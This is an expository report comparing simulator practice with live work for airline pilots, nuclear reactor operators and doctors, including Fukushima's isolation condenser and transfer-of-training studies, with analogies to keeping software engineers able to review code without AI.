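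The FAA asked airlines to encourage hand flying both in training and on normal scheduled flights. Pilots could fly by hand when the workload was low and they were outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical spacing. The FAA also noted that pilots on long flights with extra crew might get fewer opportunities to do so.

Three years later, the FAA could not tell whether the alert had worked. For the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and the FAA offices that supervise them. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, but it had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually and had not checked whether airlines had given them more opportunities to do so.

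Auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General expected pilots to have fewer chances to fly manually, because the busiest airports were using more of the new satellite-guided routes, which rely on automation. They also cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that scored pilots on a five-point scale, where 4 met the FAA's standard. Average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns. Monitoring, the pilots' other main task on an automated flight, had also received little attention, and only 5 of 19 initial simulator training plans specifically mentioned it. The FAA accepted one of the audit's two recommendations and part of the other.

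Both the rules and the advice have become stronger since then. Exercises in stalls, upsets and hand-flown departures became compulsory in 2019. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and possibly entire flights where practicable. It advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them. Instead, it said the captain should decide each time whether to hand-fly, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) added that an airline's policy should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying. The FAA still lists this guidance as active.

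European regulators are more cautious than the FAA about hand flying on the line. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages it "when feasible" but calls for a careful assessment of the conditions first, noting that the FAA's guidance suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying makes flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

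All of this guidance on line flying is advisory, so an airline can comply with the regulations without counting how often each pilot flies by hand. The problem the auditors identified in 2016 may therefore persist. Most of the data needed to solve it already exist, because flight recorders on US airliners log when the autopilot is engaged. Airlines could compare those records with simulator scores to find out how much hand flying a pilot needs, which is the evidence the FAA wants before anyone sets a quota.

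### How the work is divided

Airline pilots now do nearly all their emergency practice in simulators. A US airline with a level C or D simulator can use it for almost all its pilot training and checking. The main exceptions in the eCFR are supervised flying for pilots new to an aircraft or role, and the line check, in which an examiner watches the pilot on a real route. Europe's evidence-based programme also keeps an assessment on real routes.

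Ordinary flights give pilots frequent practice in varied weather and traffic, which a few days a year in a simulator can't. This practice adds little expense because the pilots are already in the cockpit and the flight is going anyway. That may be part of the reason regulators recommend it. But no one has proven that the practice must happen on real flights, and more frequent simulator sessions devoted to basic flying might work as well. How far any simulator practice transfers to the aircraft is a separate question.

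A software team that copied the airlines would rehearse rare failures in exercises and still have engineers review some ordinary changes without AI. It should log those unaided reviews from the start, so that after a year it can check whether engineers who did more of them also found more planted errors.

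## How do nuclear plants divide practice between simulator and control room?

Nuclear operators practise accidents in a simulator and keep up ordinary control-room work on real shifts, and US rules set a minimum for each. Nuclear power is the strongest test case for taking practice out of live work, because all operators must be able to handle accidents that almost none of them will ever face. In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated in *Task I.A.4*, a review of whether plants needed better simulators, that a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, had about an 8 in 100,000 chance of a core melt per year. At that rate, someone who worked at one reactor for 30 years would have about a 1 in 400 chance of its core melting in that time, and they might well be off shift when it happened.

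Live work can't give reactor operators all the practice they need for emergencies. Pilots get some practice for difficult approaches by hand-flying ordinary ones, but a reactor usually runs steadily at full power. Rankin, Bolton and colleagues pointed out in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Operator Licensing and Training*, a 1984 report for the NRC, that operators then spend long periods just monitoring displays. Practising many emergencies on a real plant would be unsafe and could damage it.

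### The two-year training cycle

US plants use "plant-referenced" simulators, each of which reproduces one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets crews follow that plant's procedures. The rules for operators are in Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Operators' Licenses* (1987), which the NRC has amended several times. Every operator must complete a requalification programme lasting no more than two years, and the plant must start the next one promptly. Operators must also pass a written exam and an annual operating test, which samples tasks such as responding to alarms, controlling the systems that remove heat from the reactor, and working as part of the control-room team.

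The standard programme lists 27 events and manoeuvres. Operators must go through 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years.

| Examples | How often | Can operators use a simulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up and shutting down; controlling steam generators or feedwater by hand; changing power by at least 10% under manual control | Every year | Yes, for anything they don't do at the plant |
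| Losing reactor coolant, electrical power, feedwater or the flow of coolant through the core | Every year | Yes, but it must be the one approved for operating tests |
| A stuck control rod, a broken steam line, a failed nuclear instrument, or a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction | Every two years | Yes, but it must be the one approved for operating tests |

Several of these items, such as controlling feedwater by hand, give operators direct practice in fallback skills. The programme must also require each operator to take part in some real or simulated changes to the nuclear reaction, depending on what plant equipment is available. Senior operators get credit for directing the work as well as for doing it.

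A plant can replace the standard list with its own programme if the NRC approves. It designs the programme by analysing what operators need to do, setting training objectives, and revising the training according to how people perform on the job. This resembles the evidence-based training that some airlines use. The written exam and annual operating test are still compulsory.

Nuclear operators get far more simulator time than pilots. *Authorization of nuclear power plant control room personnel* (2006), the International Atomic Energy Agency's comparison of national practices, cites a survey in which reactor operators averaged 193 hours of continuing training a year. Typically about 100 hours or more were in a simulator, compared with 16 a year in Europe's evidence-based programme for pilots.

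### Keeping the simulator like the plant

A simulator becomes less accurate when the plant changes and the software isn't updated to match. Travers (1999), in *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55*, warned the NRC's commissioners that a typical simulator could be a mixture of the current plant, an older version of it and planned changes not yet made. An operator could therefore learn a response that is no longer correct, which is called negative training.

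The NRC therefore requires plants to test the simulator's performance throughout its life, keep the results for four years, and correct any differences they find. Inspectors can ask to see failures the plant hasn't fixed yet. If they judge the simulator unsuitable, the plant can't use it for operating tests or requalification training until it is suitable again, as the NRC explained in 2001 in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of new rules.

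Simulators are hardest to verify for accidents, which operators can't practise anywhere else. A plant can compare a simulated startup with a real one, but for a major pipe break it usually has only a prediction to compare against. According to Rankin and colleagues, the 1981 industry standard required the simulator's most important readings to match the plant's within 2% during steady operation, but in an emergency they only had to move in the same direction as the real readings would. The industry has revised the standard several times since.

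### What operators get from real shifts

To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, in addition to simulator training. Full-time shift workers will easily meet this minimum, so it probably matters most for managers and instructors who hold a licence but spend most of their time on other work.

A shift counts only if the person fills a position that requires a licence and is responsible for its duties. Watching a colleague work doesn't count, and neither does time in the simulator. This is stricter than the recency requirement for US airline pilots, who can meet theirs entirely in a simulator.

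Operators who do not meet the requirement must work 40 hours under supervision, in the position they will return to, before they can work independently. During this time they tour the whole plant and carry out all the required shift handovers. The plant must also certify that their qualifications are current.

The tour and the handovers suggest that the NRC thinks a simulator can't give operators coming on shift the current knowledge they need, such as which pumps are under repair and which alarms have a known cause. Bainbridge called this knowledge "working storage", and it soon goes out of date. Operators on shift also deal with maintenance staff and colleagues out in the plant, and they have to stay attentive through hours in which little happens. A simulator could reproduce those quiet hours, but it would be expensive.

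Control room shifts give operators little practice with accidents. They mainly keep operators familiar with the plant and the people in it, so operators also need simulator practice to prepare for accidents.

Countries seem to have no agreed basis for setting the number of shifts. The IAEA found that some required three per quarter, while others required 20 a year or two weeks every six months. Germany linked retraining to the length of the absence. Someone who had done the job for less than two weeks in the past six months needed at least a week of training before returning, and someone away for six months to a year needed at least two weeks. After more than a year, they had to retake the competence exam. The US minimum is 40 hours however long the person has been away. Germany's approach fits the evidence on skill decay better.

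The US rules in force in July 2026 don't set a different balance between simulator and live practice for advanced reactors. Part 55 covers plants licensed under Parts 50, 52 and 54 of the federal nuclear regulations, whatever their design, though crews can skip listed events that don't apply to their plant. The NRC has developed a separate licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53, which is outside Part 55's stated scope, so the shift minimum described here doesn't automatically apply to plants licensed under Part 53. A lower minimum may be reasonable for a simpler plant. Operators of research and other non-power reactors already need only four hours of live work a quarter, or six supervised hours if they fall short.

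### From Three Mile Island to the 2001 rule

The NRC used to put much more weight on practice at the real reactor. Under its 1976 guide, licence applicants started up the plant and raised its power to a set level, or instead made five significant changes to the nuclear reaction. Until 1987 the NRC held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to plant experience. The industry and the public agreed, because the technology was uncertain and few plants had a simulator of their own.

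The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew attention to how poor simulator training could be. The operators had trained on a vendor's simulator that differed significantly from their control console. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a report mainly about Fukushima by the US industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), lists this mismatch among the factors that contributed to the 1979 accident. Time's *Human error is to blame* described the official report's findings that the operators worried too much about overfilling the reactor with coolant, prevented the emergency cooling system from doing its job, and refused to believe instruments showing that the core was dangerously hot.

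Training on a simulator from that period might not have prepared them much better. Later studies for the NRC found that existing simulators were acceptable only near normal operating conditions. They were especially weak when the coolant was a mixture of steam and water, which happens when a reactor loses pressure and its water starts to boil.

In March 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark for operators' exams to 80% and added heat transfer and thermodynamics, according to its *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island*. The NRC also added training on limiting core damage. In early 1981 it began requiring every applicant to pass a simulator exam, but examiners found this impossible where the simulator was very different from the applicant's plant. From January 1982, only applicants whose plants had a suitable simulator took the simulator exam. In April 1983,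 only 14 of about 75 operating US plants had their own simulator.

Rankin and colleagues assessed whether the NRC should require a plant-specific simulator at every plant, and found a strong case for using them to test operators. A written exam can't show whether someone can read instruments, work out what is wrong, talk to colleagues and operate controls at nearly the same time. Research on other jobs had also found that tests using samples of the real work predicted performance better than most conventional tests.

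Rankin and colleagues called the case for training "less well grounded empirically". Most studies measured how much training time a simulator saved on the real equipment, but a nuclear operator needs what researchers call first-shot transfer, a correct response the first time an emergency happens on the real plant. Rankin and colleagues found little research on first-shot transfer for diagnosing unfamiliar accidents. They relied instead on learning theory, evidence from aviation and the opinion of experts, who had no doubt that plant-specific simulators were better. Operators agreed, and complained that on a generic simulator they had to learn where the controls were and then unlearn it.

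The NRC also had no studies relating error rates to the realism of training when it estimated the benefit of realistic simulators. It assumed, based on engineers' judgement, that the simulators would reduce operator errors by 30%, which lowered its estimate of the core-melt rate by about 16%. It still gave the improvement high priority, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion across the industry. That was reasonable given the consequences of a meltdown, but the 30% figure isn't evidence that simulator training works.

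The 1987 rule made a simulator part of every operating test and introduced the minimum number of shifts. It also required applicants to make five significant control changes on the actual plant. Eventually every operating plant got its own simulator.

The NRC planned to use the rule's new tests to examine about a fifth of operators each year, and an operator who failed could lose their licence. By September 1987 some very experienced operators were resigning or transferring to avoid the exam, which the industry said had too much theory and memorisation. The NRC suspended it and developed a version closer to the job, with set simulator tasks. In 1992 it approved grading whole crews in the simulator rather than individuals, and in 1994 it stopped requiring every operator to pass an NRC-run exam. Plants now normally test their own operators, and the NRC inspects the programmes. A company that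 wanted to test how well its code reviewers work without AI could face similar resistance if the test had little to do with their job.

In 2001 the NRC changed the rule again to let applicants make the five control changes in the simulator. It said simulators had improved and plants had used them successfully for 14 years. Travers had also described the burden on plants restarting after a long shutdown, which had to keep interrupting their return to full power so that trainees could take turns at the reactor's controls. In a simulator, trainees could try a wider range of manoeuvres and get more individual instruction.

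The change applies only if the simulator models the reactor's most recent load of fuel and trainees can complete the planned exercise without working around faults in the simulation. It also left in place the requirements for on-the-job training and a minimum number of shifts. Travers called the five manoeuvres only a small part of an applicant's preparation.

The NRC's reasons in 2001 were mostly better technology and years of use. These are good reasons to think a trainee can learn to raise a reactor's power in a simulator, since this is a routine task that instructors can compare with the real thing. They are much weaker support for using simulators to prepare for accidents, where Rankin and colleagues had found the evidence thin. So few crews ever face a serious accident that it is hard to see how anyone could directly measure how well simulator training carries over to a crew's first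 one.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

The Fukushima accident gave investigators a rare chance to compare what operators had practised with what they had to do. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an isolation condenser, a backup system that cools the reactor by passing its steam through pipes surrounded by cooler water. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Government Investigation Committee Releases Interim Report* noted that none of the plant's other reactors had one.

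The condenser started automatically six minutes after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the operators shut off one of its two circuits and controlled the reactor's pressure by turning the other on and off, so they could evidently work the controls while the power was on. Then the tsunami flooded the plant, and Unit 1 lost all its power, including the batteries. The operators lost their lighting and readings of pressure and water level, and had trouble working out whether the condenser was still running.

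INPO reviewed the accident at the request of the plant's owner, TEPCO, and found that Unit 1's operators had trained on a simulator of Unit 4, which had no isolation condenser. They had also practised blackouts with Unit 4's procedures. They learned about the condenser mainly in the classroom and on the job, but even on the job they got almost no experience with it. Staff tested the valves periodically, yet a shift supervisor with 25 years' experience had never seen the system operate.

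This left gaps in knowledge that mattered during the accident. When the control circuits lost battery power, they automatically signalled the condenser's valves to close, and some of the responding staff didn't know this would happen. Some operators also didn't realise that the tanks held enough water for about ten hours. The shift supervisor knew and told the crew, but still agreed to shut the condenser off when steam stopped coming from its exhaust, in case it had run short of water for some unknown reason.

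Japan's government inquiry also criticised the training. Its chair presented the interim report on 26 December 2011 (Hatamura, 2011, *The 6th Press Briefing of the Investigation Committee*). According to the environmental group Bellona, the inquiry found that TEPCO had not trained operators well enough for severe accidents and that the operators had misjudged the state of the condenser.

Better technical knowledge might not have been enough, because the crew also had trouble passing on its suspicions. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) found that the operators were leaning towards thinking the condenser wasn't working. But the shift supervisor and the main reactor operator had not communicated enough about it, and the emergency headquarters never heard that this was the control room's general view.

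The plant's drills had not prepared people for that kind of confusion. INPO found that the plant didn't periodically remove displays or equipment during drills, or give the emergency team wrong information to see whether anyone would question it. Nobody had trained for accidents at several reactors at once. Staff studied severe accidents on a computer, with a refresher only every three years. The procedures also assumed that a loss of mains and generator power would last no more than 30 minutes.

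Better training might not have saved Unit 1. INPO was unsure whether anyone could have restarted the condenser after the power failed, and warned against using hindsight to suggest that different actions would have prevented the accident. But the staff's uncertainty about the condenser did lead them to set priorities based on a mistaken picture of the plant.

Fukushima is therefore poor evidence that simulators fail, since the crew never had a simulator of the system they needed. It is stronger evidence against relying on live work for rare events, because the supervisor had no experience of the condenser in use after 25 years of shifts. A simulator of the actual plant would have closed the most obvious gap in the crew's practice. But similar reactors on one site can share a simulator, so operators need separate practice on anything that only their own unit has. Similarly, if a software company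 ran all its exercises on one product's code, engineers on other products would need separate practice on whatever is specific to theirs.

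## Does simulator practice carry over to the real task?

Practice in a simulator usually carries over to the real task when people are learning a new skill. There is much less evidence that it maintains an expert's skill, and hardly any on whether it does so as well as live work. Most of the experiments come from aviation, where researchers can count how many flight hours a student needs.

### How researchers measure transfer

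In a true transfer study, people train in a simulator and are then tested in a real aircraft, while in a quasi-transfer study they are tested in a simulator that stands in for the aircraft. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 transfer studies of aeroplane pilots published since 2004, only ten of which tested pilots in a real aircraft.

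When researchers test pilots in a simulator, they can give every pilot the same weather and fail an engine just after takeoff without endangering anyone. But they can't detect a habit that works in the simulator and fails in the aircraft. Emergencies, the main reason for having simulators, are also the hardest thing to test in real flight.

For students, the usual measure of true transfer is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

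transfer effectiveness ratio = real-task hours saved / simulator hours spent

Researchers at the University of Illinois introduced the ratio in 1971, after an experiment with student pilots. One group spent 11 hours in an old ground trainer, the AN-T-18, and then needed about 9 fewer hours in the aircraft than students who had trained only in the air, a ratio of 9/11, or about 0.8. Another group spent 11 hours in a newer trainer, the GAT-1, and saved 11 flight hours, a ratio of 1.0. Neither trainer reduced total training hours, but ground hours cost less than flight hours.

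The ratio falls as people spend longer in the simulator. Povenmire and Roscoe, who had also run the earlier experiment, randomly assigned new students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in the GAT-1 for *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (1972). The table covers the 46 students who passed their final flight check.

| Hours in the trainer | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Saved per trainer hour, on average | Saved by each trainer hour beyond the previous group's |
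|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The average overstates the value of the later hours. Over 11 hours in the trainer, students still saved an average of 0.68 flight hours per trainer hour, but each of the last four hours saved only about ten minutes of flying. A trainer hour cost $16 with an instructor and an aircraft hour cost $22, so a trainer hour had to save at least 0.73 flight hours (16/22) to pay for itself. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours. At those prices, three hours in the trainer cut the total cost per student by about $66, while 11 hours raised it by about $11.

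The first hours in the trainer probably save the most flight time because they teach basic control and procedures that students would otherwise have to learn in the air. After that, students increasingly repeat what they know or work on things the trainer reproduces poorly. They also need some flying, however long they spend in the trainer. Povenmire and Roscoe thought that, in practice, it took about 25 flight hours just to introduce every procedure and manoeuvre in the test.

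The exact savings are uncertain. The differences between groups were statistically significant when the researchers counted hours to the final check (p = 0.0014), but the end of the semester limited when students could take that check. When the researchers instead estimated when each student had reached a fixed standard, the savings were nearly the same but were not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

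The GAT-1 also seemed to work less well than before. On the fixed-standard measure, 11 hours in it saved 11 flight hours in 1969 but only about 7 in the second experiment. This may have been chance too, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors had lost their enthusiasm. The machines were new in 1969 but often broken by the second experiment. If they were right about the instructors, a good result from one organisation's exercises may not last, even if it keeps the same equipment.

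The ratio measures training hours saved, so it is the wrong measure for fallback skill. An engineer whose AI reviewer has just failed needs simulator practice to carry over on the first real attempt, and Rankin and colleagues found little research on this first-shot transfer.

### Results from flight training

In 1992, Hays and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of simulators in military pilot training. They started with 247 reports and found 26 experiments with enough data to combine, 19 on jets and seven on helicopters. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, more than 90% of the jet comparisons favoured training in both a simulator and an aircraft over training in an aircraft alone. Such consistent results are hard to dismiss, but an airline can't use them to predict how much better its pilots will be. Both groups also flew, so the results support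 adding simulators to flying but don't show whether simulators can replace it.

Carretta and Dunlap reviewed 13 more reports in 1998. According to Neal and colleagues' summary, some of these found that pilots improved over roughly the first 25 simulated missions and then levelled off, much as the savings did in Illinois. Several suggested that a simple simulator, or practice on only part of a task, could be enough. Carretta and Dunlap also complained that there were too few true transfer studies. Neal and colleagues described the newer studies one by one and did not calculate an overall effect.

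In a true transfer study at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, *Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots*, Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty (2006) compared 18 beginners who trained only in an aircraft with 20 who did 60% of their training in a simulator that didn't move. The second group had to reach the licensing standard for each task in the simulator before trying it in the air, and had only about 28 hours of real flying. The researchers counted attempts instead of hours. Simulator-trained students needed an average of 1.4 attempts at the preflight inspection in the real aircraft, compared with 3.6 for the others, and most of the 34 tasks showed significant transfer.

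Macchiarella and colleagues had expected ratios similar to the one Stewart and colleagues found in 2000. In Stewart's experiment, 10 trainees first practised eight tasks in a fairly basic simulator, and 21 did not. Each attempt in the simulator saved about 0.55 of an attempt in the aircraft.

More recent work is also mostly positive. *Flight Simulators and the Effectiveness of Transfer of Training in Aviation* (Zarlengo, 2025) reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that simulators bring a consistently strong benefit, with no evident adverse effects. The claim about adverse effects is too optimistic for virtual reality. *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (Somerville, Lynar and colleagues, 2026) noted that earlier results for headsets ranged from a gain of 1.82 standard deviations to a loss of 1.67, so some people flew worse after the training.

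Their own experiment found a gain of 0.95 standard deviations. Sixty students took a flying test before training with a headset, and 46 others took it afterwards. But the test used the same software, controls and flight pattern as the training, with an ordinary monitor in place of the headset. The students had clearly learned to fly that pattern on a computer, but the experiment didn't test whether they could fly it in a real Cessna.

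### How realistic does a simulator have to be?

Moving platforms make airline simulators more expensive, and experienced pilots seem to gain little from them. In a 2012 meta-analysis, De Winter, Dodou and Mulder combined 24 comparisons of training with and without motion. AVweb's *Simulator Training* quotes their conclusion that there was "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft".

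The detailed results depend heavily on how researchers tested people. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman, 2011) reported figures from the analysis shortly before it was published. Training with motion improved performance by 1.19 standard deviations when the test was in a simulator with the same motion as in training, but by a statistically insignificant 0.10 when it was in a real aircraft.

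Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since nobody would try the most dangerous ones in a real aircraft. But the gap is still a good reason to distrust a training programme that tests people only in the simulator where they practised, because they may have become good at the simulator rather than the real task.

Simulator motion helps some pilots. It made a large difference in aeroplane tasks where something outside the pilot's control disturbed the aircraft (an effect of 0.84) and in helicopters, which are less stable (0.86). It made almost no difference when pilots were only making planned manoeuvres in an aeroplane (0.07). The effect was also near zero for experienced pilots (−0.01), even though their experiments tended to involve disturbances. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cautioned that the studies spanned four decades and used very different equipment.

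Bürki-Cohen and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, ran four experiments on simulator motion for the FAA. They chose manoeuvres that ought to need motion most, such as an engine failure on takeoff or a landing in shifting winds with one engine out. In the first three experiments, one group trained with motion on and another with it off, then both took the test with it on. The pilots included regional captains in a turboprop simulator, experienced crews in a Boeing 747 simulator modified to move more realistically, and pilots new to the Boeing 717.

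In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go compared a moving simulator with a fixed one that had a vibrating, moving seat. They analysed results from 40 pilots with fewer than 500 flight hours, who all took the test in the moving simulator.

None of the four experiments found a benefit from motion large enough to matter in operation. Pilots reacted slightly faster to an engine failure when they could feel it, but they didn't control the aircraft any better, and the moving seat alerted them just as well as full motion. Few pilots noticed when the motion was off. The results about motion are convincing, especially because simulator tests tend to exaggerate its benefits. But they don't establish that either kind of training works in a real aircraft, because no pilots were tested in one.

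Finding a fault in a radar set or a diesel engine is more like code review than flying is, and realism seems to matter more for this kind of task. In *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals*, Doozandeh and Hedayati (2022) combined 57 experiments from 25 studies, with 1,481 participants. They graded each simulator by how much it looked like the real equipment, from abstract diagrams or logic symbols up to video, three-dimensional graphics or real circuit boards. They also graded how well the training transferred. The table gives the number of experiments in each category.

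| Realism of the simulator | Low transfer | Medium transfer | High transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| High | 1 | 4 | 17 |

About 77% of the most realistic simulators produced high transfer, compared with 48% of the medium-realism ones and 25% of the least realistic. In their abstract, however, Doozandeh and Hedayati rank medium-realism simulators first.

A smaller analysis of ten studies that reported enough figures also favored more realistic simulators. The most realistic simulators beat the least realistic by 2.82 standard deviations, though that estimate came from only three comparisons. Their advantage over moderately realistic simulators was 1.51 standard deviations, but correcting for missing studies reduced it to 0.39, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

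Realism had a statistically significant effect only among trainees who already had training or a technical background. That would matter for fallback skill if it held up, because the people who need the practice are already skilled. But the result rests on eight experiments from three papers, with five of the experiments from one 1982 study of aircraft engines, and even the trainees with this background were not experts.

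The troubleshooting and motion results are compatible if realism helps only when it gives people information they would use on the real job. Pilots can get nearly everything they need from their instruments and the view outside, but a mechanic may depend on how a real component looks or behaves when it fails.

Code reviewers work from text on a screen, which an exercise can easily reproduce. It can use the team's normal review tool and old changes whose faults engineers have since found. Conditions such as a deadline or a colleague who insists that the change is fine are harder to copy.

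### Medical training and real patients

Doctors learn largely by treating patients under supervision, so medicine allows a comparison between simulators and learning on the job that flight training mostly lacks. McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results*, compared traditional clinical education with simulation that included deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a task with feedback and work towards a set standard. Across 14 studies, the overall effect size was 0.71 in favour of simulation (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76).

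This is some of the best evidence that exercises can be a better way to learn than live work. But the simulator groups also got clear goals, repetition and immediate feedback, while doctors on a ward practise on whichever patients arrive. Much of the advantage may come from this coaching, so a company that put its reviewers through a monthly drill without it shouldn't expect the same result.

The benefit of simulator training looks smaller when researchers measure effects on patients rather than knowledge and skills. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011) pooled 609 studies, mostly comparing simulator training with no training. The gains were around 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations for knowledge and skills, about 0.8 for behaviour with real patients, and 0.5 for effects on patients. Different studies contributed to each figure, so the decline doesn't directly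 measure how much of the benefit is lost between the simulator and the ward. Still, scores in training probably overstate the improvement in real work.

Wayne and colleagues (2008) studied whether simulator practice carried over to real cardiac arrests at a US teaching hospital. All the junior doctors had taken the standard course in advanced resuscitation. The second-year doctors had also rehearsed cardiac arrests on a patient simulator, and the third-year doctors had not. The researchers checked the records of real cardiac arrests against the American Heart Association's guidelines. The doctors with simulator practice responded correctly 68% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the others.

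The doctors who did worse had an extra year of hospital experience, but that apparently didn't make up for less rehearsal of an event as rare and hurried as a cardiac arrest. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the training, and the second-year doctors may have done better partly because their training was more recent. They also followed the guidelines more closely, but that doesn't prove that more of their patients survived.

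McGaghie, who worked on both the 2011 review and the resuscitation study, advocates this kind of training. *Deliberate Practice and Mastery Learning* (McGaghie, 2021) describes apprenticeship approaches to medical education as dated. This advocacy doesn't invalidate the results, but more results from people with less invested in the method would be reassuring.

### Do simulators keep experts in practice?

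Most of these studies tested whether people could learn a skill. The students in Illinois and Florida had little or no flying experience, and the junior doctors were still in training. The Volpe Center tested experienced pilots, but only to compare two ways of using a simulator. Practice that can teach a skill from scratch probably also helps maintain it. But these studies don't show how much practice an organisation's experts need, or whether they could stop doing the live work.

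In a 2004 study that Neal and colleagues describe, Taylor and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They gave 75 pilots an instrument proficiency check, which tests whether someone can still fly safely without seeing outside. A third took it in a trainer based on a personal computer, a third in a more advanced trainer and a third in a light aircraft. Everyone then took a second check in the aircraft, and the three groups did about equally well.

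That is mildly encouraging for simulators. But the pilots had only one check each before the final test, so the experiment can't show what would happen to people who practised only in a simulator for a year. With 25 pilots in each group, it could also have missed a fairly large difference. Results on the first check did not predict results on the second, which suggests that a single session is an unreliable way to decide who is still competent.

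In 2005, McDermott studied how 63 qualified pilots maintained their instrument skills. Each pilot practised in one of two kinds of trainer and then took a test in the more advanced kind. No group practised in an aircraft, so the experiment compared the trainers with each other but not with live flying.

US rail regulators face almost the same decision for qualified staff. Federal rules require in-person refresher training on train brakes, but during the pandemic the regulator began granting waivers that let companies use simple computer simulators instead. Kourtellis, Staes and Bruzek (2025), in *Web-based Simulator Training and Skill Transfer*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Railroad Administration. They concluded that simple simulators can help people retain knowledge for several months, especially with repeated practice, although people may forget a lot over time whichever kind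 of simulator they use. Much of their evidence came from other fields, including healthcare and aviation, and they called the review a first step towards finding out whether simulators could replace the in-person course.

A software company could run the missing comparison fairly cheaply. Half its reviewers would spend two hours a week checking live changes without AI, and the other half would spend the same time on coached exercises. After six months, the company could plant errors in the ordinary review queue, with a safeguard to stop them reaching customers, and count how many each group found unaided. A test on old changes would be easier to arrange, but it would resemble the exercises and could give the exercise group an unfair advantage.

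## Do rehearsed responses hold up when the failure is a surprise?

Pilots usually respond well to a failure that looks like the one they rehearsed. They do worse when a failure comes without warning or in an unfamiliar form. Varied and unannounced practice seems to help, but the evidence comes from a few small simulator experiments.

### Faults that nobody has foreseen

Bainbridge objected that simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults. They also can't reproduce some predictable ones, because engineers may not know how the system would behave in a fault that has never happened. She therefore thought training for extreme situations should concentrate on general strategies rather than specific responses. Training can't cover unknown properties of a plant, but operators can practise solving problems with the information they have. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions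 and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

Bainbridge still saw a use for set responses. If a failure leaves the operator a little time, a response practised until it is automatic can give them more time to think. But this takes frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and the trainers must understand the system's failures well enough to cover every category.

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that modern aircraft can get into too many states for checklists to cover them all. They also expect surprises to become rarer and more individual as automation improves. The Flight Safety Foundation has pointed out that airline pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while the critical events in accident data are often ones hardly anyone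 expected.

A general strategy can be simple. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a set of callouts that researchers tried with flight crews. Without needing to know what has failed, the pilots set the nose to the horizon and the power to 80%, and level the wings. They then analyse what is wrong before deciding what to do.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In a study published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergency matched their training. They frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

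The emergencies were windshear near the ground, an engine failure on takeoff, and an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* lists what the researchers measured, including response times, height lost, errors and the share of successful recoveries. Overall, when the emergency was a surprise, the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less well.

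Geven blamed drills that leave out the step of recognising the emergency. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on the next takeoff practises the response but doesn't have to work out what has happened.

The pilots may have struggled because the emergencies looked unfamiliar or because they weren't expecting them. Landman, Groen and colleagues isolated the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once as a surprise (*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, 2017). Half the pilots had the surprise first.

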